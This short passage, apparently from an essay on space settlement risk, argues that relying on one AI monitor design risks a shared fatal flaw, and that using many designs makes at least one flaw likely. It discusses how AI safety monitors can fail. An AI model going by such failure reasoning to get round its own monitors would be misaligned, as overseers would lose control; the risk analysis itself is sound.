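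If every settlement relies on the same AI monitor, a flaw in it could destroy them all. Suppose every ship carries the same monitor, and its design has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. The total risk then can't fall below 1 per cent, however many worlds people settle. Using 200 different designs would avoid a single shared flaw, but if each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one was flawed would be 87 per cent. If a technology let one star system destroy all the others, one flawed monitor could be enough to lead to the loss of every settlement.
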